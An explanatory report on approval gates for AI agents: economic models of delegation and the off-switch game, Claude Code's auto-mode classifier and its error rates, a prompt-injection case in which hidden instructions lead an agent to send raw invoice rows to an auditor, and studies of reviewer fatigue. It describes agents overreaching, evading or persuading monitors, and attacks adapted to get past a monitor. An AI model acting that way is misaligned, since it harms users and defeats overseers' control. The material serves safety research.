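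Armstrong and Vickers also consider agents that must make an effort to find projects, and this weakens the case for random acceptance. Suppose the agent has to search before it knows whether B is available. If the principal always refuses A, searching raises the agent's expected payoff from 0 to 4.9. If she accepts A half the time, searching raises it only from 4.5 to 6.25, so the agent will search only if the effort lowers its payoff by less than 1.75. If she accepts A seven times in nine, the agent gains nothing from searching.

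### Proposing what looks good to the approver

The agent in Rasmusen's example proposes the patch because it prefers the patch. An agent may also propose the wrong project because it expects the principal to approve that one more readily. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) call this pandering. It can happen even when both sides agree which project is better, if the agent minds a refusal more than the principal does.

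Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, combine pandering with bias and find that one can offset the other. In their example, a city is deciding whether to build a bridge, a pool or nothing. Only one of the two projects would succeed, with equal odds for each. An adviser from outside the city, who pays none of the cost, has information that points to the right project 70 per cent of the time. The adviser recommends a project before anyone knows the cost, and the city then learns the cost and approves or refuses.

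Suppose a successful bridge is worth 1 to both the city and the adviser, while a successful pool is worth 0.5 to the city and t to the adviser. A city that trusts the adviser will approve a bridge at any cost up to 0.7 and a pool at any cost up to 0.35. All costs up to some high maximum are equally likely, so a bridge is twice as likely to win approval as a pool.

When the adviser's information favours the pool, recommending a bridge doubles the chance of approval but lowers the chance of success from 70 to 30 per cent. The adviser therefore recommends the pool only if 0.7 × t is at least 0.3 × 2, which means t must be at least about 0.86. An adviser that values the pool at 0.5, as the city does, always recommends the bridge, so the city learns nothing from the recommendation.

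An adviser that values the two projects equally (t = 1) is more biased than the one that shares the city's tastes, but it gives honest recommendations. By Chiba and Leong's formulas, the city's expected payoff is over a fifth higher as a result. Too much bias causes the opposite problem. Once t exceeds about 4.7, the adviser begins to recommend pools when its information favours a bridge.

A city that can swap the recommended project for another may learn less from its adviser. Suppose a successful pool is worth only 0.4 to the city. Even when the adviser honestly recommends a pool, building it is worth 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, before costs, while building a bridge against the advice is worth 0.3. Under pure advice, the city would always switch to the bridge, so the adviser's information would be useless. At an approval gate the city cannot switch, so a moderately biased adviser recommends honestly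 and the city's expected payoff is about 14 per cent higher. Letting the city edit "pool" to "bridge" would remove this gain.

In a second example, a local committee bears the same cost as the city, so the city might let it decide. Suppose a pool is again worth 0.5 to the city. If it is also worth 0.5 to the committee, a gate and full delegation are equally good. If it is worth 0.3 to the committee, the gate is about 6 per cent better by Chiba and Leong's formulas. If it is worth only 0.05 to the committee, full delegation is 16 per cent better, because at a gate the committee recommends a bridge every time. When the committee decides for itself, it still never chooses the pool, but it builds the bridge only when its information suggests the bridge is worth the cost.

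The city could also discourage pandering by holding the two projects to more similar standards. Suppose the outside adviser shares the city's tastes, and the city commits to approving bridges that cost up to 0.57 and pools that cost up to 0.49. A bridge is then only slightly more likely to win approval, so the adviser has no reason to misreport. The city's expected payoff is about 15 per cent higher than when the adviser always recommends a bridge. But the city has to turn down some bridges worth building and approve some pools that cost more than they are worth, and that commitment is as hard to keep as refusing every patch.

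## Deciding which actions need approval

A reviewer who has to judge every proposed action will not have time to examine each one. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal who knows too little to improve on a proposal accepts it, which gives the agent real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

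### How overload shifts control to the agent

In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and rises as their interests align. The agent learns what every project is worth with probability e, and the principal with probability E. Each can raise this probability by putting in more effort.

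If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its favourite and she accepts, because αB is better than nothing and a project chosen blindly could be a disaster. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. Before subtracting her effort, her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

She has more authority here than at a strict approval gate because she can replace the agent's project with her own, though only when she is informed.

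The agent benefits from its effort only when the principal is uninformed, because otherwise she makes the choice herself. The more she investigates, the less reason the agent has to do so. Suppose B is 1, α is 0.8 and one principal divides her attention evenly among several agents. Each agent values its own favourite project at 1, and exerting effort e reduces its utility by e²/2. The principal's effort reduces her utility by 0.3 times the square of the sum of her probabilities of becoming informed.

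| Number of agents | Chance she is informed about a project | Chance the agent is informed | Chance the agent's choice goes ahead | Her payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 64% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 0.72 |

With four agents, the principal has lost most of the real authority, but she earns more from each agent because they investigate more. Aghion and Tirole found that the best number of agents always leaves her overloaded, meaning that one more agent would lower her profit if the agents' effort stayed the same. Being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable. They point out that agents would have no reason to believe a promise to spend her time on something else, such as golf.

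In this example, full delegation would be better still, at 0.8 per agent. Aghion and Tirole assume in their analysis of overload that full delegation is worse, for instance because the agent could sometimes impose a very bad decision. People often put approval gates on AI agents for the same reason.

Close supervision does not always weaken performance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Under monitoring, more checking makes the agent behave better. Their model fits second-guessing an AI agent's software design better than it fits stopping the agent from leaking passwords, which is closer to monitoring. Close supervision also may not reduce an AI agent's initiative as it does an employee's, unless developers train the agent on reviewers' decisions.

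The principal is willing to accept unexamined proposals only if she assumes that the agent's favourite project is worth something to her. If one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules that project out with evidence she can check. For the database table, an access log might be enough, but the agent's assurance that nobody needs the records would not be.

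The model also helps identify which decisions the principal should keep. If both sides are informed, she loses (1 − α)B by letting the agent choose, so approval matters most where the stakes are high and interests diverge. She should also keep decisions on subjects she already knows well, because she needs the agent's research less. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies have traditionally kept long-term investment and union bargaining at headquarters while leaving purchasing and manufacturing to divisions.

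Urgency has the same effect as overload. With little time before a deadline, the principal makes only a brief check, or none if she trusts the agent enough. An agent with a project she would dislike may therefore want to propose it late, although Aghion and Tirole note that the delay could make her suspicious.

### When asking is worth the cost

To decide whether a particular kind of action needs approval, a principal can compare the expected results with and without a gate. Let q be the chance that the action is bad, L the harm it then does, and G the value of a good action. The reviewer refuses a share d of bad actions and a share f of good ones, and each review costs c. Without a gate, the expected result is (1 − q)G − qL. With one, it is (1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − d)L − c. The gate is better when

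q·d·L > (1 − q)·f·G + c

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents. The right side is the value of the good actions she blocks plus the value of the time she spends reviewing.

Suppose that 1 per cent of actions are bad, and that the reviewer refuses half of these and a tenth of the good ones. A good action is worth 10 dollars and a review costs 1 dollar. Reviews and wrongly refused actions then cost an average of 0.99 × 0.1 × 10 + 1, or 1.99 dollars, per action. If a bad action does L dollars of harm, the gate prevents an average of 0.005 × L dollars of harm per action. The gate is therefore worth its cost only if a bad action would do more than about 398 dollars of harm.

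The principal can also forbid the action, which gives her a result of zero. With the same numbers, forbidding it is better than a gate once the harm exceeds about $1,582, because the reviewer lets half of the bad actions through. She should therefore allow the action without approval when the harm is below $398, require approval between $398 and $1,582, and forbid it above that.

L, the expected harm from a wrong action, depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. For example, deleting a table might destroy data worth $10,000 that a backup can restore for $200. If the backup works 99% of the time, the expected harm from a wrong deletion is $298, and the agent can delete without asking. If it works only 95% of the time, the expected harm is $690, and the deletion needs approval. With no backup, the principal should forbid the deletion unless her reviewer catches more than 92% of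 wrong deletions.

Aghion and Tirole also consider letting the agent start without approval while the principal keeps the right to stop the project later at some cost. The principal then intervenes only when the wrong project would cost her more than reversing it. The agent keeps more initiative than if it needed prior approval, and the principal keeps more control than under full delegation. This suits actions that do little harm before someone can reverse them.

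The calculation also shows how good a reviewer has to be. There is a range of harms for which approval is better than both allowing and forbidding only if

d > f + c / ((1 − q)G)

In the example, this means catching more than 20 per cent of bad actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the principal's reviewer did no better and the other numbers stayed the same, the principal should never ask for approval. She should allow the action if the harm is below 990 dollars and forbid it otherwise.

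Sending a reviewer more requests can lower d for the requests that matter. Suppose an agent takes ten risky actions a day, each with a 5 per cent chance of doing 2,000 dollars of harm, and 90 routine ones, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of doing 200 dollars of harm. Suppose also that the reviewer catches half of the bad actions if she sees only the risky ones, but 15 per cent if she sees all 100. Reviewing the routine actions then prevents less than 3 dollars of expected harm a day, but it reduces the harm prevented among the risky actions from 500 dollars to 150. Including the routine actions would therefore be a mistake even if her time were free and she never refused a good action.

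The hardest number to estimate is q, and the gate can change it. An agent may make more mistakes if it relies on the reviewer to catch them, as in the vote that Garfagnini and colleagues studied. It may also stop proposing bad actions if it expects the reviewer to refuse them.

In practice, people judge these quantities informally. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access and more reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive commands. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because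 people may approve out of fatigue.

### When an AI has a reason to ask

An agent may also have to decide for itself whether to ask for approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an AI would want to ask. The AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The AI wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is, while the human knows whether the action would benefit her. In the standard model of an approval gate, the agent is instead the better informed party.

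Suppose the AI believes an action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 9 if the human always decides correctly, because she stops the action only when it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

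The AI may lose this reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. When acting is the AI's next-best option, the comparison is the same as for an approval gate with no review cost, except that q is now the AI's own belief. If the AI puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent and the human stops half of the harmful actions, the AI should wait only if she blocks fewer than about 28 per cent of the good ones. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent, this limit falls to about 2.5 per cent. If the AI is certain that the action is good, even a tiny chance of a mistaken refusal makes it act without waiting.

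Sometimes this is the right outcome. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an AI that is wrongly certain also has no reason to ask the person who could correct it.

Their model of human error is fairly optimistic because the human in it errs mostly when little is at stake. For example, at one level of noise in their formula, she blocks an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time but permits one worth −50 about once in 22,000 times. But a reviewer who clicks "yes" out of habit may approve a disastrous command as readily as a harmless one. If her answers are unrelated to the value of the action, waiting for her answer is never better than the AI's best alternative.

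Later work examined how uncertain the AI should be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an AI that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences and the AI estimates how much she values each outcome. If she is not fully rational, the AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But uncertainty alone is not enough. In the numerical example, an AI that estimates a 10 per cent chance of harm should still act without waiting if the human blocks 30 per cent of good actions and catches half of the harmful ones.

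All of this assumes that the AI shares the human's interests. An AI with different interests would judge a refusal by its own losses, so uncertainty about the human's preferences might give it no reason to ask for approval.

### When the human also chooses whether to look

In the off-switch game, the human always considers the request. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a series of decisions in which she might not. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer added to the agent chooses "play" or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". She can change the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

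Overman and Bayati's first theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy is safe for the human. It applies to games with a potential function, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. If the control layer gains by playing instead of asking, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on the layer's strategy, so she gains too unless this term falls. They also assume that asking is burdensome. Under these conditions, a move towards autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human.

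These are strong conditions. If both players receive the same payoff, for example, anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as requirements for designers to meet when they set costs and penalties, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the designers describe what the human values.

When both sides choose at the same time, they can also get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose an action has an even chance of doing 50 units of harm, asking adds a loss of 1, overseeing adds a loss of 2, and both players bear all these losses. If the layer asks and the human oversees, she prevents the harm and they each lose 3. If the layer plays and she trusts, they each lose 25 on average. Neither can reduce that loss alone, because preventing the harm requires the layer to ask and the human to oversee. An ordinary approval prompt avoids this problem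 because the reviewer sees the request before she decides how closely to examine it.

Overman and Bayati's second theorem shows that when a shared reward penalises both safety violations and interaction, there is a safe pair of strategies that uses the least oversight. With this pair, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone in a way that remains safe.

In simulations, the two sides learned to coordinate. In one test, the developers added lava to a grid after training the agent. The simulated human didn't know the agent's goal and intervened by picking a random move that avoided the lava. The control layer learned to ask near the lava and the human learned to oversee there, so the agent finished its task without touching the lava. A second test used two language models as the AI and the human in simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety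 violations, but neither test included a real person, who might get tired or stop reading.

### How current systems sort actions

Most products rely at least partly on fixed rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order for applying them. The system blocks anything that matches a "deny" rule, runs anything that matches an "allow" rule, and sends everything else to a person. Huang and Zhou classify actions by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone can undo it. These criteria cover L but not q, so a designer also needs to know which actions the agent tends to get wrong.

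Allow rules tend to broaden over time. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 21 production systems let users write policy rules and 16 let them limit what the agent can reach. But each click on "always allow" widens the agent's permissions, and they found no principled mechanism for narrowing them again. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules covered a program such as Python, which can run almost any other command.

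Writing rules in advance may also protect users less than they expect. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having an AI model review it.

Some systems add a level of supervision between asking for approval and forbidding an action. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" requires the user to supervise it as it works (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, summarising OpenAI's documentation). Singapore's governance framework for AI agents calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user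 chooses to include. Unusual behaviour belongs on the list because it can be a sign that q has risen.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. For dangerous actions, proving this takes a long record. If a bad action would do 10,000 dollars of harm and the other numbers are as in the first example, the gate remains worthwhile until q falls below about 0.04 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that q is that low, the principal would need to see about 7,500 independent actions without a bad one. Even that record would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when an attacker controls what it reads.

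Approving a whole plan also reduces the number of requests, because the reviewer considers the agent's approach once instead of judging dozens of commands one by one. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject one, including matters of taste. Approving a plan protects the user only if the system checks that later actions stay within it.

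### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

A system can also have another AI model answer some of the requests. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no production system that relied on a model to judge the user's intent in this way, but Claude Code's auto mode now does. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and on 22 October announced a similar change for most of its Claude apps.

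Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks, since the user can review edits through version control. A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands could otherwise bypass the classifier.

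The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders only the actions the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and found that the classifier performed worse when given both the explanations and the material. This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which an agent that only wants approval cannot argue for it credibly.

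Anthropic published the following error rates for a version of the classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands from employees | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

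The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

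The same cost calculation works with these rates, again assuming that 1 per cent of actions are bad and a good action is worth 10 dollars. If the classifier costs almost nothing to run, using it is better than allowing everything when a bad action would do more than about 5 dollars of harm. The threshold for the human reviewer was 398 dollars. If a bad action would do more than about 5,800 dollars of harm, forbidding the action is better than relying on the classifier alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

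When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

More recent tests also favoured auto mode, but all the figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could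 explain part of this gap.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the system with hidden malicious instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded when the models ran with permission checks turned off, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. In a separate test, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

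Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the classifier that checks it. Preventing the classifier from seeing what the agent has read makes this harder, but the classifier then cannot always distinguish a file or job name the agent found in a reliable source from one it made up.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, using measures suited to each system's risks, autonomy and context. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

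The article does not generally require approval before each action, so live monitoring with a way to intervene may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations the Commission proposed to postpone, and the final amendments are now in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August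 2028 as the start date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A new agent that ranks job applicants will therefore need to meet Article 14 from December 2027, while one that only edits software will usually fall outside it.

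## Designing the approval request and testing whether reviewers catch bad actions

Real reviewers often misread proposals or skip reading them, whereas the principal in models of an approval gate reads each one and draws the right conclusion. The share of bad actions that reviewers refuse depends on what the request shows them and how many requests they have already answered. That share is d in the cost-benefit rule for deciding which actions need approval, so a designer who misestimates it will require approval for the wrong actions.

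### How an allowed step can complete a forbidden task

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, even though the user said to send only the totals.

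The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which calls this a cumulative authorization failure. The reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps, whereas a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In the standard model, she at least knows what the proposed action would do, but the effect of sending report.csv depends on what the agent put in it.

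A complete log of the agent's steps would contain the missing fact, but the reviewer would have to search for it. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows it to her. The screen shows the user's original instruction word for word and lists the exact tool, file and recipient, which come from a separate recorder and not from the agent's description. Just above the decision buttons, it states the combined effect of the steps: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the earlier steps behind this statement so that the reviewer can open and check them. It doesn't label the action a violation, so she still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

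### Four versions of the same request

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 people and gave each of them one of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each person answered 12 requests, half of them harmless and half in breach of the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some ran to 12 steps. The 960 decisions came out as follows:

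| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

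The second and third screens add information, while the ledger only reorganises what the third screen contains. Most of the improvement came from the added information, which cut the unsafe approval rate (the share of bad requests that reviewers accept) by 22.5 percentage points. The ledger cut it by a further 8.3 points, from 39 bad approvals out of 120 to 29.

The ledger's effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, scenarios and participants, the researchers estimated it at −7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger may have prevented a large share of the remaining bad approvals, made no difference, or done slight harm. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for showing reviewers more of the relevant facts than for arranging them in a ledger.

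The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval around that estimate only just excludes zero. Participants found the two screens about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the short description. Reviewers still have to read the ledger, but it seems to spare them some of the work of piecing together what happened.

Reviewers also refused more harmless requests as the screens became more informative, from 10 of 120 with the short description to 17 of 120 with the ledger. A test has to report both the unsafe approval rate and the rate of harmless refusals, because a screen that simply made people nervous would also lower the unsafe approval rate. Here, reviewers became better at telling bad requests from harmless ones as well as more suspicious, since their refusals of bad requests rose by 31 percentage points and their refusals of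 harmless ones by only 6.

The ledger didn't help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 out of 30 of these bad requests with the log and 7 out of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for such chains and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

All the participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and only 20 saw each screen. The researchers did not preregister the study (publish their analysis plan before collecting the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. The biggest obstacle to applying the figures is that half the requests were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A reviewer at work may go days without seeing a bad request.

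### What a better request is worth

The measured rates can go into the cost-benefit rule. As before, suppose that 1 per cent of actions are bad and that a good action is worth 10 dollars. Assume also that a review with the short description costs 1 dollar and that the cost of other reviews rises in proportion to the median decision time, so a review with the ledger costs 2.04 dollars. The table shows the range of harm for which asking is better than both allowing and forbidding the action. The last column shows the net gain per action from asking instead of allowing everything, when a bad action would do 1,000 dollars of harm.

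| Screen | Asking beats allowing above | Forbidding beats asking above | Net gain at 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 406 | 1,468 | 2.7 |
| Exact details | 428 | 1,725 | 3.2 |
| Full log | 534 | 1,937 | 3.1 |
| Ledger | 454 | 2,673 | 4.1 |

The short description has the lowest break-even point because it takes little time to read and leads to few mistaken refusals. It is the best of the four for harms a little above 406 dollars. Once the harm exceeds about 530 dollars, the ledger's higher catch rate outweighs the extra reading time. The ledger also lets the principal keep using the agent for some actions she would otherwise have to forbid. A designer could reasonably use a short prompt for moderately risky actions and a fuller one for serious ones.

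When the harm is 1,000 dollars, the full log does worse than the exact details. Reviewers who had the full log caught more bad requests, but that benefit was outweighed by the time they spent reading it and the additional good actions they refused. At higher harms, the full log would do better.

These results depend on reviewers staying as alert as they were in the study. If the other figures stay the same, the ledger isn't worth using at any level of harm once reviewers catch only about 35 per cent of bad requests or fewer. For the short description, the threshold is 18 per cent. A reviewer who stops reading also answers faster, so the gate takes less time as well as preventing less harm.

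### Testing the monitor behind the screen

The ledger can show a reviewer only what its monitor has found. The monitor is a program that tracks which files came from which. When the agent writes a new file using several others, the monitor treats the new file as descended from all of them, whether or not the agent copied anything sensitive. Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for a clean result.

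Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without human reviewers. At 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's instructions, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The 107 comprised 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. At 120 harmless points, the monitor wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two.

The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. Without its memory of earlier steps, it found only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations, so a check that looks at one action at a time would miss most of them. Without the user's instruction to compare against, it found 30, and its false alarms tripled. A general warning that a file is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own restriction.

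In another test, the monitor could block actions by itself while two small language models worked through tasks that contained attacks. Blocking reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. With blocking on, each model also finished four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

Those results depend on the monitor seeing everything the agent does. When the researchers hid part of the record, the monitor found 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and because it blocked whatever it could not assess, the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks. When the researchers adapted attacks to the monitor, its score fell to 60 of 80. The tests used many variations of 24 attack templates, so they cover a narrower range of attacks than the number of runs suggests.

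Hossain and colleagues propose that a monitoring program block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. This would use the reviewer's time where she is most likely to have a fact the program lacks. It would also add a new risk, because a reviewer who relies on the program's summaries may approve an action when the summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people deliberately wrong summaries to find out whether they notice.

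### Approval fatigue

Reviewers who face many requests tend to accept them without examining them, a tendency known as approval fatigue. Anthropic gave it as a reason for building auto mode and reported at the time that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent.

The company's study of 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Testers caught only 13.6 per cent of these commands. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

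Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers also had no files of their own to lose.

People without a software background also approve many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately let through about 40 per cent of these overreaching actions.

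| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 24% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 39% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | one per session | 86% |

Reviewers did worst in the study where bad requests were rarest, as expected if people become less careful when problems are rare. But the studies also used different people, tasks and screens, and nobody has yet varied only the frequency of bad requests.

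Yan's worst-performing group, the participants who wrote their own policies, set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Fewer prompts did not make these reviewers stricter, so fatigue can't be the only reason people approve overreach. Some may have liked what the agent offered to do, even though nobody had asked for it.

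### What practitioners say they do

Software practitioners describe their own reviewing more favourably than these experiments suggest. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overstate their diligence.

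The interviews help explain the decline. One practitioner said they stopped worrying about familiar requests after a while. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast agent. A third, a few hours before a deadline, read nothing and only tested whether the result worked.

But practitioners don't relax equally about all requests. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they look harder at requests they did not expect. If they do, an average catch rate understates how well they catch obviously dangerous commands and overstates how well they catch harmful ones that look routine, as in the invoice file example.

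Many users eventually stop reviewing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic says that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

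Growing trust may explain only part of the rise. Anthropic notes, in text that also appears as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise may reflect users finding a setting they had always wanted. Experienced users also still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that they interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. They seem to be replacing approval in advance with watching and stepping in, which works only for actions they can stop in time or reverse.

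### When damage gets past the reviewer

Public reports of accidents show how review fails in practice. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. Actual harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

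They concluded that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the agent asked for approval without telling the user what would happen. Some reports fall into both groups. So in most of the 105 reports, the agent never showed the user a request that she could have misjudged.

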